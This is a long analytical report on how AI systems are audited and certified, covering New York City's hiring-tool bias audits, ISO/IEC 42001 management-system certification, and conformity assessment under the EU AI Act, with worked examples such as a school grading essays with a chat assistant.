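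The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such a tool, or may have given it too little weight for the law to apply. Others may have emailed their notices, which the students could not see because they did not submit applications. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds no audit and cannot tell whether the employer needed one. When they contacted the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. One employer said it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York.

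Employers also have a reason not to publish bad results. The law's fines are $500 to $1,500 a day, but a published ratio below 0.8 could help someone bring a much more expensive discrimination case. Of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected, only 9 were below 0.8. They could not establish why, but some auditors had told researchers that clients paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

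Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 auditors and other experts for *Auditing Work* and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing system. Industry lobbying had narrowed the definition of a covered tool so far that most companies considered theirs exempt. Auditors struggled to get data, partly because the law places duties on employers while vendors often hold the information. Auditors also disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor.

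The larger collection from Gerchick and colleagues contains more unfavourable results, with at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53 per cent of the audits. This conflicts less with the earlier study than it appears to, because a single report can contain dozens of ratios and is counted if any one of them is low. The later study also covered many more audits.

Missing information makes the ratios harder to trust. In 83 per cent of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown, and in several, these applicants far outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that if *s* of *n* known members of a group advance, and *x* applicants are unknown, the group's true selection rate lies between *s*/(*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*). For example, if 40 of 100 known women advance and another 50 applicants of unknown sex are all women, the women's selection rate could be anywhere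 from 27 to 60 per cent. If the rate for men is 50 per cent, that range could mean serious discrimination against women or a modest advantage for them.

On this extreme assumption, 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. On the more plausible assumption that the unknown applicants had the same mix of sexes and races as the known ones, 28 per cent could have been.

### Enforcement

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law. This was likely to work badly, because applicants rarely know how much weight an employer gives a score. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the findings in December 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the comptroller called enforcement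 "ineffective".

*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that most of the test calls the comptroller's staff made to the city's helpline never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer. The department had reviewed 32 companies with published audits and found little wrong, but the comptroller's staff identified 17 potential violations, on matters such as audit quality and auditor independence. Timko and Schmidt wrote the paper for DCI, a consultancy that carries out many of these bias audits and stands to gain from stricter enforcement.

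The department replied that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had limited resources. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and part of another. It agreed to check that employers renew their audits each year and to consult the city's technology office. But it refused to look into why it received so few complaints or to set up a process to find violations without them. These refusals matter more than most of the recommendations it accepted, because an employer that publishes nothing is the least likely to attract a complaint.

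The department's approach may be changing. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm alert from November, describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research division under Sam Levine, a former federal consumer protection official who became commissioner this year. The firm expects more aggressive enforcement and advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use, though its alert focuses more on pricing and subscriptions. New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

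### What the audit leaves out

An auditor does not have to check whether the tool picks good workers. Software that chose applicants at random would have impact ratios close to 1, given enough applicants, but would be useless to the employer. A low ratio does not by itself prove illegal discrimination, because American law sometimes allows an employer to justify a disparity. Judging that justification would take evidence about what the job requires and how well the scores predict performance, and the city does not require either kind of evidence.

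The audit also omits disability and age. A tool could reject everyone over 55 and still have perfect ratios for sex and race. In 2023, the federal employment regulator settled its first case of algorithmic hiring bias, which involved software that automatically rejected older applicants.

The audits also mostly leave out how recruiters use the scores. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the 20 applicants with the highest scores, and these are 16 men and 4 women, women's chance of an interview is a quarter of men's. The published ratio doesn't show this difference. Gerchick and colleagues call the median cut-off unrealistic for this reason.

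Selection rates may combine the software's recommendation with a recruiter's decision, because the rule's example counts the women "selected for an interview after use of" a tool. The recruiter's choices could therefore make a biased tool look fair or a fair one look biased. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules largely leave auditors to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The law also allows an audit to exclude data from particular periods, as long as the summary discloses this.

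Finally, an audit can be out of date before its year is up, because the rule does not require a new one when the vendor updates the software or the employer raises the cut-off score. The FDA, by contrast, expects the maker of a medical device to test each planned update before releasing it. Yearly renewal also seems inconsistent. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 versions of only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and some of those appeared to reuse data from the same period as the 2023 versions. Without a version number for the software, they often could not tell whether a ratio had changed because the tool had changed.

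### The case for a narrow statistic

Despite these faults, a simple ratio has the advantage that other people can check it. They need only the number of applicants and the number selected in each group, not the vendor's code. Gerchick and colleagues found tables in which the published selection rate did not match the published counts, an error that would be much harder to spot in a general statement that a tool was fair. The ratio also takes little work to calculate. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe software their company built to run the required tests, though they also list problems with the data and the choice of metrics.

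A fixed formula also limits the auditor's discretion. Without one, an auditor asked to certify "fairness" would have to choose a definition, and a client could look for an auditor whose definition suited it. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), written by practising auditors, favours checking systems against fixed criteria but accepts that a purely mathematical view of bias is inadequate. Auditors have still not applied the formula uniformly. In 54 per cent of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues studied, at least one ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the rate of the most selected group.

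The main argument against the narrow audit is that people mistake it for a broad one. When the law took effect, news reports suggested that companies would have to prove their software was free of bias. One vendor announced that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version of the audit did not give the number of applicants in each group. An employer that fully complies with the law can mislead applicants in the same way.

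That is a serious objection to how companies describe the audit, but it does not make a broader audit preferable. The city could keep the ratio but require each employer to publish figures for its own real applicants beside any pooled ones, using its actual cut-off score and identifying the job and the software version. These figures would be just as easy to check. Gerchick and colleagues also recommend a central public register, with employers submitting an audit before they use a tool. To deal with null compliance, the city would also need to require employers without an audit to declare whether they use such software and, if so, why they think the law does not apply.

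## ISO/IEC 42001 and the certification of organisations

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, applies to organisations, whereas New York's auditors certify a few numbers about a hiring tool. A certifier examines who in the organisation is responsible for AI, how it looks for things that could go wrong, and whether staff follow its rules. The standard contains no test that an AI system has to pass, so it can cover any organisation that develops, supplies or uses AI. A start-up with ten staff could hold the same certificate as one of the world's largest cloud computing companies.

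### What a company has to do

A management system is the set of policies, objectives and routines that an organisation uses to do something reliably. In a restaurant, a food safety system might consist of a rule about fridge temperatures, a chart where staff record the temperatures, a manager who reads the chart and a procedure for when the fridge breaks. Certifiers have long audited such systems for quality, under ISO 9001, and for information security, under ISO/IEC 27001. ISO/IEC 42001 applies the same approach to AI.

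Suppose that a vendor of software for sifting job applications wants a certificate. It has to:

1. describe its context, including whether it develops, supplies or uses AI, whom its software affects and which activities the management system will cover;
2. assess the risks, using its own criteria for how much risk is acceptable;
3. assess the software's impact on individuals and society, allowing for foreseeable misuse and for the setting in which customers will use it;
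4. choose controls to deal with the risks, with the help of an annex that lists 38 of them, on subjects such as data quality, testing, event logs and information for users;
5. write a "statement of applicability", which records the controls it has adopted and justifies leaving out the others;
6. audit itself, report the results to senior managers and correct the causes of any failures.

The context of use enters mainly at the third step, where the vendor makes the judgement. If the vendor sells to 400 employers, it will probably describe a typical one. The assessment may not cover an employer whose recruiters have stopped reviewing rejections.

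The controls leave similar room for judgement. For data quality, the vendor defines the quality its data needs and then ensures the data meets that definition. Some flexibility is unavoidable in a standard meant for both hospitals and games companies, but two vendors can satisfy the same control with very different data.

### From scope to surveillance

India's accreditation board, NABCB, assesses certifiers using a checklist that contains the rules they must follow, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026). The vendor first proposes a scope, such as "development and support of applicant-screening software". The certifier must make sure the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system. Otherwise, a vendor could get its certificate by leaving out its most troublesome product.

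The vendor also has to say whether consultants helped it prepare, and whether it will withhold anything confidential, such as source code or raw data. If the certifier decides it cannot audit the system properly without this material, the audit cannot take place until the vendor arranges access.

In stage 1 of the audit, the auditors mostly read documents, such as the vendor's AI policy and risk assessment. They then judge whether the vendor is ready for stage 2 and write a report. In stage 2, they interview staff, watch them work and examine records to check whether the vendor does what its documents describe. If the policy requires a bias test before every release, they might pick five of the last 50 releases and ask for the test results.

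Auditors have to warn the client that they have seen only a sample. If five of the 50 releases had skipped the bias test, a random sample of five would miss all of them 58 per cent of the time.

When auditors find a skipped test, they record a "nonconformity" but cannot recommend a solution, because that would make them the vendor's consultants. The vendor has to find the cause and correct it. The certifier verifies the correction of a major nonconformity before granting the certificate, but accepts a suitable plan for a minor one. People who took no part in the audit decide whether to grant the certificate.

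The certificate normally lasts three years. The auditors return within 12 months for a surveillance audit and again the following year, then reassess the whole system in the third year. Surveillance audits can be narrower than the original, but they always cover complaints, changes, the vendor's internal audits and its response to earlier nonconformities.

Between visits, the vendor has to report anything that may affect its management system's ability to meet the standard. NABCB's examples include a new owner, new key staff and major changes to processes, but not replacing the language model inside the product. Although the list is not exhaustive, a vendor could reasonably conclude that it need not report a new model that went through the usual procedure.

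The certificate must identify the version of the statement of applicability that the auditors used. It must also include a notice that it does not authorise product labelling. The vendor may not put the certifier's mark on its software or imply that the software itself is certified.

### The chain above the certificate

The vendor's customers have to trust the certifier, which must itself meet certain standards. ISO/IEC 17021-1 covers all certifiers of management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006, *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), adds requirements for AI. A national accreditation body assesses the certifier against these standards, partly by watching its auditors at work.

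ISO/IEC 42006 bars certifiers from advising their clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, and from outsourcing the audits. Each auditor needs at least four years' experience in information technology or data protection, including one year related to AI, and at least 24 hours of relevant training. One year is little experience for judging how a company tests a language model, though the team as a whole must have the technical knowledge that the scope requires. Experienced AI auditors are scarce, and until the end of 2027 a team leader can count three information security audits in place of three AI audits.

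In September 2025 UKAS, Britain's accreditation body, had seven certifiers close to accreditation and 12 more in progress. Its assessors were observing audits in Britain, the United States, China and India. UKAS gave the first accreditation to BSI, the British Standards Institution, that November. LRQA and ISOQAR, two other certifiers from the first group, have since received theirs. ISOQAR had its accreditation by March 2026, according to Manufacturing Chemist's *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation* (2026). The pilot is now over, and UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)* describes assessments as part of its normal operations.

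On 18 August 2026, UKAS also accredited PECB to certify people who implement or audit AI management systems (PECB, 2026). This fills part of the gap in accredited qualifications that the British government noted in 2025.

This chain makes it more likely that auditors are competent and independent. The accreditation body checks that the certifier audits properly, and the certifier checks that the vendor manages AI properly, but nobody in the chain has to test whether the software treats applicants well. When UKAS announced BSI's accreditation, it described the standard as "ensuring that systems are safe, transparent", but a management system certificate cannot guarantee this.

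### How many certificates, and what one of them covers

It is unclear how many organisations are certified to ISO/IEC 42001. GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) reproduces the usual international count of certificates, including 1,474,118 for quality management and 96,709 for information security, but ISO/IEC 42001 is not among the 16 standards it lists. In BSI's own survey, 26 per cent of respondents said their organisation was taking steps to align with the standard. BSI sells certification, and "taking steps to align" can mean much less than passing an audit.

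One of the early certificates went to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, which announced it in November 2024. This was eight months before ISO/IEC 42006 came out, so the AI-specific rules for certifiers did not yet exist in their final form. AWS lists four services in the scope:

| Service | What it does | An example of what the certificate leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | Gives customers access to AI models from Amazon and other companies | Whether a bank's loan adviser built on one of those models gives sound advice |
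| Amazon Q Business | Answers employees' questions using their company's documents | How often it gives a wrong answer |
| Amazon Textract | Extracts text and data from scanned documents | How well it reads a doctor's handwriting |
| Amazon Transcribe | Turns speech into text | Whether it makes more mistakes with some accents |

The certificate covers how AWS manages AI in providing these four services. It does not cover the applications that customers build with them, or Amazon services outside the list, such as the image-analysis software Rekognition. It also does not certify the other companies whose models AWS offers through Bedrock.

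In November 2025 AWS passed its first surveillance audit "with no findings", meaning that the auditors found no departures from the standard in what they examined. This is a good result for a company of its size, but it does not show how accurate any of the services are. AWS tells customers that the audit gives them further assurance about its commitment to responsible AI and about their own ability to build applications responsibly. The claim about AWS's commitment is fair, but whether customers build responsibly depends mostly on what they do.

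### How a certified company can sell a bad product

The certified vendor might test a new version of its software and find that women advance at 60 per cent of the rate of men. Its policy requires a bias test before each release and a manager's signature if the result is poor. If the manager decides the risk is acceptable, signs and releases the software, an auditor who picks this release will find a complete set of records.

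The audit is meant to establish, among other things, whether the management system is effective, and a good auditor might still argue that a system that lets such a product through is not. But the auditor judges effectiveness against objectives the vendor chose. If one of them was "test every release for bias", the vendor has achieved it. The auditor also does not have to decide whether the release was lawful because, as NABCB notes, a certification audit of a management system is not an audit of legal compliance.

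Defenders of process certification reply persuasively that AI products change too quickly for any other kind. If a vendor updates its software every week, a test of the March version reveals little about the April one. Evidence that the vendor tests every version and holds back those that fail stays useful for much longer.

The FDA's change control plans for medical devices rest on similar reasoning, but FDA staff review the performance targets for new versions in advance. ISO/IEC 42001 has no equivalent review, so the vendor can set its pass mark low or leave the matter to a manager. Process evidence is most valuable when someone outside the company has approved the pass mark, and a customer could ask for this in a contract. Under ISO/IEC 42006, a product certification scheme can also use a management system certificate to avoid repeating work. AIUC-1, a newer certificate for AI agents,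 includes technical tests, and the EU AI Act has a separate quality-management standard.

Some critics think that even the process evidence goes out of date too quickly. *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (Lupo, Vo and Locke, 2026) argues that periodic audits based on documents cannot keep up with AI agents, which use software tools on their own and may exist only for the length of a task. It proposes continuous monitoring, which companies already use in cybersecurity. The method links each claim a company makes to a control, and each control to evidence that software can check. The hiring vendor might claim that every release passes a bias test. If a release went out without a test result, the claim would fail that day, perhaps ten months before the next surveillance audit.

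This would catch skipped tests far more reliably than a sample of five releases, but it would miss a test that was too easy, because Lupo and colleagues reduce the evidence to success or failure and somebody still has to define success. There is also little evidence for the method so far. They demonstrated it by applying Australian government guardrails to Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, and rated it above 13 existing frameworks on a benchmark they had designed.

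### A review of one system

Assessors can also examine the process behind a single AI system. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, by Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), presents a prototype for such a review, developed at Carnegie Mellon University with partial funding from the accounting firm PwC. They classify ISO/IEC 42001 as a tool that organisations use mainly to govern themselves, and wanted one that outsiders could apply to a particular system.

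The assessor first identifies the leaders who wanted the system, its designers and developers, the staff who put it into service, its users and the people it affects. The assessor interviews them about each stage of the system's life, from the reason for building it to monitoring after release, and collects data, code and documents. A "maturity matrix" then describes four levels of practice for each topic, from "lagging" to "industry-leading", with separate grades for process and outcome.

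One topic is whether the system fits the way the organisation works. A team gets the lowest grade for process if it never considered how people do the job now. It gets the lowest grade for outcome if the old way is better in every relevant respect. The assessor combines all the grades into one of four overall verdicts. The first is that the assessor had too little access to judge, so a company that withholds evidence cannot receive a favourable verdict.

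The researchers tried the prototype on two systems, each at an organisation with more than 1,000 employees. The first was a tool that attached standard tags to a private company's business documents, which the company had already abandoned. Four employees took part in interviews. The designer described "building something that no one was asking for", and one of the company's leaders said it had been eager to show that it was doing something with AI, despite little evidence that the tool was feasible.

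The second, still being tested, was a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. The researchers interviewed seven people, three of them users. One user wanted to know how the tool affected people who needed housing but had no way of finding out. Three successive teams had worked on the tool, and some knowledge of it had left with them.

An auditor for ISO/IEC 42001 might have sampled the document tagger and found a signed business case. The interviewers asked the people involved about this one tool and discovered that the case was poor, but too late to save any money. Kim and colleagues suggest that organisations with little to spend should pay for a review when they are deciding whether to build a system.

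Six experts from finance, the car industry and a non-profit also assessed the prototype after a ten-minute presentation. Most thought it sound and easy to learn. One said it suited general-purpose AI less well, and three said it needed changes for companies that buy their models from others. One could not imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to an outside review, saying that internal teams know the business better.

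The trials had a serious gap because the researchers collected no data on how well either system performed and interviewed nobody who had applied for housing. They therefore tested the interviews much more thoroughly than the grades for outcomes. Their method is a promising way to find out why a system exists and who was consulted, which a test of the model would miss, but it still has to be used alongside the model's test results.

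### "Fast and easy"

A review based on records and interviews takes time, and the company paying for it usually wants it done quickly. American accountants have seen this pressure cause problems with SOC 2 reports, in which an accountant examines a company's controls over its customers' data. Many businesses will not buy from a software supplier that doesn't have one.

In February 2026 the Journal of Accountancy published a warning, *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*. Dozens of companies now sell software that automatically gathers evidence for a SOC 2 report, and some promise results within weeks or hours. Most are not accounting firms and cannot sign the reports, so they refer clients to networks of accountants who can. Some of the marketing alludes to thousands of reports a year. Terry O'Brien, a director at the compliance firm Schellman, said of one kind of report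 that any five would be "exactly the same, with a different client logo".

The people quoted have a commercial interest, because they work for firms that these services undercut. The article also gives no count of bad reports. The software companies reply that their tools make SOC 2 more efficient and open it to more businesses. The accountants accept that collecting evidence automatically can be better than taking dozens of screenshots.

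In May, the profession's own body, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), issued an alert about SOC 2 risks to the accountants who inspect other firms' work, as the Journal of Accountancy reports in *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. Engagements with identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests do not meet professional standards. Because one file can look good by itself, reviewers who suspect a problem may need to compare about five from different partners.

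The same could happen to ISO/IEC 42001. The vendor wants a certificate, its customers want to tick a box on a purchasing form, and neither has much reason to pay for a more thorough audit. Certifiers have some protection against this pressure, because they must calculate a minimum audit time and may not go below it, and the ban on outsourcing makes it harder to set up referral networks like those for SOC 2. But these rules bind only certifiers that accept them, so a buyer should check that the certifier is accredited for this standard.

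Thin audits would also be harder for outsiders to spot under ISO/IEC 42001 than under SOC 2. A SOC 2 report describes a supplier's controls to its customers in detail, so a customer with several reports can notice that they match. An ISO/IEC 42001 certifier gives its audit report to the client and keeps it confidential. On request, it will confirm little more than the client's name and location, the standard, the scope and whether the certificate is still valid. A buyer who wants to know what the auditors examined has to ask the supplier, which can refuse.

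## The EU AI Act and approval for an intended purpose

The European Union's AI Act (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, 2024) regulates AI systems mainly by their intended purpose. The same language model faces light rules when a shop uses it to answer questions about opening hours, and strict ones when a bank uses it to decide who gets a loan. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI, whereas the Act requires evidence about a particular system and its stated purpose. For most uses under the strict rules, the company that makes the system judges this evidence itself, and no authority approves the system before it goes on sale.

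### How the Act sorts systems

The Act bans a few practices. Since 2 December 2026, these have included selling AI meant to create realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Other systems, such as chatbots, mainly have to disclose that they are AI, and most software faces few or no new duties. General-purpose models have separate rules and a code of practice.

The strictest rules short of a ban are for "high-risk" systems. A system can enter this class in two ways. It may be a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, or be such a product itself, if that product needs an outside assessment. Medical devices and lifts are examples. Or it may have a use that appears in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas:

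1. biometrics, such as face recognition;
2. critical infrastructure;
3. education and vocational training;
4. employment;
5. essential services, such as credit and public benefits;
6. law enforcement;
7. migration, asylum and border control;
8. justice and democratic processes.

Within each area, only the listed uses count as high-risk. For example, software that rates individuals' creditworthiness is high-risk, but software that rates only companies, from their balance sheets, is not.

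A provider can claim an exemption for a listed use if its system poses no significant risk, for example because it only does preparatory work for a human assessment. Systems that profile people do not qualify. The provider must document its reasoning and register the system, and the authorities can overrule the provider's claim.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classify a system by its intended purpose, so adding a human reviewer would not be enough to avoid the rules. This would make them harder to get around than New York's, where an employer can escape the bias audit by giving a tool's score little weight. The draft would also treat several AI modules as one system if together they influence a decision about a person, so a vendor could not avoid the rules by splitting its hiring software into harmless-looking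 parts.

### The definitions that carry context

The Act defines a system's intended purpose as "the use for which that system is intended by the provider", including its "specific context and conditions of use". The provider's instructions, sales materials, public statements and technical documents help establish this purpose. A careful provider of a grading system might specify short mathematics answers written in German by pupils aged 14 to 16, with a teacher checking every fail. Such a specification resembles the operational design domain of a driverless car, and the provider can use it to decide what to test.

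Vendors of general chat assistants usually prefer a broader description. Under draft guidelines that the Commission published for consultation in May 2026, an assistant presented as suitable for almost anything would count as high-risk unless its vendor consistently excluded high-risk uses. Excluding them only in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertisements showed teachers grading essays. This demanding reading of the law may not survive. The draft could change, and even a final version would not bind the EU's Court of Justice.

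The provider also has to assess the risks of "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which the Act defines as use outside the intended purpose that may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or from interaction with other systems. If the instructions tell teachers to check every fail, but each teacher has 150 exam papers to return by Monday, some will skip the check, so the provider cannot assume that teachers will follow the instructions.

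A change to an AI system is a "substantial modification" if it is made after the system goes on sale or into use, was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment", and either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose. The system then needs a new assessment, and whoever made the change becomes its provider.

### From technical file to CE mark

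Suppose that a company wants to sell software for grading school exams. Once the high-risk rules apply, it will have to:

1. identify the risks of the intended purpose and of foreseeable misuse, and reduce them until it judges what remains to be acceptable;
2. meet requirements on data quality, automatic logs, instructions for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity;
3. write a technical file that describes the system, its purpose, its development and its test results;
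4. set up a quality management system, with procedures for testing, for handling changes and for dealing with complaints and incidents;
5. complete the conformity assessment;
6. sign a declaration of conformity, which makes the company legally responsible for the claim, then add the CE mark and register the software in an EU database;
7. monitor how the software performs after sale, correct faults and report serious incidents to the authorities.

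The fifth step differs most between systems. Some providers use "internal control", checking their own quality system, technical file and development process against the Act. Others need a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to carry out assessments. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 43* and a 2026 amendment on products divide the cases as follows.

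| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Areas 2 to 8 of Annex III, including exam grading, hiring and credit scoring | The provider |
| Biometrics, if the provider has fully applied the official European standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometrics, if those standards are missing or the provider has applied only part of them | A notified body |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever the law on that product requires, often a notified body |

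For biometric systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities will use, a public supervisory authority takes the place of the notified body.

The CE mark on a grading system therefore means that its maker has declared it compliant. Buyers can easily mistake this for an independent assessment, since the same mark appears on products that a notified body has examined. They can tell the difference by the notified body's identification number, which follows the mark if such a body took part.

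The division seems poorly matched to the risks. A lift with an AI safety component may need an outside assessor, but software that decides who gets a job or passes an exam does not. The Commission can extend assessment by notified bodies to areas 2 to 8, but it must first consider how well internal control works and whether there are enough notified bodies.

### A school that grades exams with a chat assistant

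A secondary school subscribes to a general chat assistant. One of its teachers writes detailed instructions, adds a marking scheme and connects the assistant to the school's exam records, so that it proposes a grade for every essay in the final history exam. Teachers can change the grades.

Evaluating learning outcomes is a listed use in the education area, so this grading system is high-risk even though teachers review the grades. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, anyone who makes a system high-risk by changing its purpose becomes the provider. The school can become the provider without altering the model. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, reaches the same conclusion about a company that uses a prompt template to turn a chat assistant into a recruiting tool.

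The school's position depends heavily on what the assistant's vendor has told its customers.

| The vendor's description of the assistant | Provider of the grading system | What the vendor owes the school |
|---|---|---|
| For planning lessons, with no ban on converting it to high-risk uses | The school | Technical documents, known limitations and access for testing |
| Not to be changed into a high-risk system | The school | No duty to cooperate or hand over documents |
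| Suitable for almost anything, including grading | Probably the vendor, under the Commission's draft | Instructions for use and a system that meets the high-risk requirements |

Most vendors would probably choose the second description, because a clear and consistent ban keeps the assistant out of the high-risk class and frees the vendor from helping a customer who ignores it. A school that ignored the ban would be legally responsible for a system whose model it cannot inspect. Article 25 also requires providers and their suppliers to agree in writing on the information and access that the provider needs, but it does not specify how this fits with the vendor's right to refuse help. A vendor could also cancel the subscription of a school that breaks its terms.

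If the school is the provider, it has to assess the assistant together with the teacher's instructions, the marking scheme, the link to the exam records and the review by teachers. A vendor's general test scores would help little. The school would need to compare the assistant's proposed grades on past essays with those of experienced examiners, and look separately at the results for pupils with dyslexia and pupils still learning the language. It should check whether a pupil can gain marks by hiding an instruction to the assistant in an essay. It should also plant some wrong grades to see whether teachers correct them.

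Then the school would have to write the technical file, set up a quality management system, carry out the internal control and sign the declaration. Few schools could do this well. Small and medium-sized enterprises may use a simplified technical file and a simpler quality system, but a state school might not count as an enterprise.

The school is also the deployer, because it uses the system. In that role it has to:

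- follow the instructions for use, which in this case it wrote itself;
- assign oversight to trained staff who have the authority to overrule the assistant;
- make sure that what it feeds in is suitable, such as legible scans of complete essays;
- watch for problems, and stop using the system if it becomes dangerous to pupils' interests;
- keep the logs for at least six months;
- tell pupils that an AI system helps to grade them.

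State schools, and private schools that provide a public service, must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. They can reuse relevant parts of their data protection assessments.

The school would have only the deployer's duties if it bought software that another company had designed and assessed for grading history essays. Buying such software is the better choice for almost any school, even if it costs more than the chat assistant.

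The boundary is less clear when staff use an AI assistant for part of the work. Schnurr describes university teachers who use one to draft exam questions and sample answers, then grade by hand against those answers. He finds this case hard to classify and warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary users into providers. Drafting questions seems far from evaluating students, but drafting sample answers is closer, because a mistake in one could lower the grade of every student who got that question right. Schnurr wrote the paper for the think tank CERRE, with support from its members Apple and Microsoft. Vendors of general-purpose AI have an interest in where the threshold lies.

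### When the system changes

Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, even if the current user keeps using the system. For systems that continue to learn, changes to the system and its performance do not count as substantial modifications if the provider predetermined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical file.

This resembles the American change control plan for medical devices, except that a provider of hiring or grading software approves its own plan. Providers can therefore reduce their later work by describing many possible changes at the start. They should have evidence that each change would be safe, but no outsider has to check that evidence before the software goes on sale.

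Schnurr illustrates the difficulty with a retailer that buys software to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. Its personnel department later uses the software to choose employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses applicants' videos. He considers these changes together likely to be a substantial modification, which would make the retailer the provider. He is less sure about smaller changes:

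- The retailer uses the software for all its vacancies.
- It retrains the model on the past year's applications.
- It adjusts the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off, using settings that the vendor supplied.
- The vendor replaces the underlying language model with a newer version.

Each of these changes could affect who gets an interview. Whether one requires a new assessment depends largely on what the provider covered in the first. Even when a full reassessment is necessary, the provider does not have to redo everything, because according to Schnurr, the EU's general guide to product rules lets manufacturers keep existing tests of anything the change does not affect.

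The school could prepare for a new version of its chat assistant in the same way. It might keep a fixed set of past essays, run them through each new version and accept it only if errors stay below a limit for every group of pupils. But this works only if the school controls when the new version arrives. If the vendor replaces the model overnight, the school may not notice until the grades look strange.

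Changing one AI system can also cause problems in a second, unchanged system. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses several AI systems from different vendors. One estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to set how readily its alarm sounds if the patient gets worse afterwards. The first vendor updates its model under a plan it declared in advance, and its estimates for elderly patients improve. The alarm may now perform worse because its maker tested it with the old estimates. Neither vendor has necessarily made a substantial modification, and it is unclear who should reassess the combination.

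### The position in late 2026

No provider has to complete this process yet. The high-risk rules were due to start applying on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026) came into force a week earlier and postponed them. The rules for uses in Annex III, such as exam grading, will apply from 2 December 2027. Those for AI in regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

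Systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption covers a type of system rather than each copy, so a vendor that sells one copy of its hiring software in November 2027 can keep selling the same design for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption spares companies from reassessing all their old products at once, but it also gives them a reason not to improve those products, as the EMA's rules do for AIM-NASH.

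The European Parliament and Council attributed the delay partly to a lack of harmonised standards. These are European standards that the Commission requests and whose references appear in the EU's Official Journal. If a provider follows one, the authorities presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers, which is called a "presumption of conformity". Following a standard is voluntary, but a provider that does not must show compliance another way.

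The Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for the standards for high-risk AI systems in May 2023. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that they missed the original deadline of April 2025 and then the extended deadline of August 2025. The first standard, on quality management for AI providers, came out in October 2026 after circulating in draft as prEN 18286. The others were still in development.

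Like ISO/IEC 42001, the new standard covers a provider's procedures and does not set how accurate its product must be. But ISO/IEC 42001 is not a harmonised standard under the Act, so following it gives a provider no presumption of conformity.

How the standards bodies work has also drawn criticism. On 27 November the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Her request matters because the standards will largely determine what providers do in practice.

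Notified bodies are also at an early stage. The Omnibus attributes part of the delay to slow preparation by national governments. It also introduced a set of codes for what each body may assess, including separate codes for emotion recognition and for systems based on generative AI. The Commission must publish a list of designated bodies, so providers can check whether any body holds the codes they need.

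To avoid a shortage of assessors, the Omnibus lets bodies that already assess products such as medical devices also assess the AI in them, if they meet certain conditions. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. According to the law's preamble, this interim power lasts 18 months from July 2026, so it would end about six months before the rules for those products apply. Manufacturers will therefore depend on national authorities to process the applications quickly.

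### Whether a standard can settle what is acceptable

The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and a remaining risk that is "judged to be acceptable", but gives no figures. Critics doubt that general standards can fill this gap. Forster, Schilling and colleagues observe in *AI Assessment in Practice* that regulations and technical standards do not make clear which methods and metrics an assessor should use. Even a standard that named the metrics would leave open how good the results must be.

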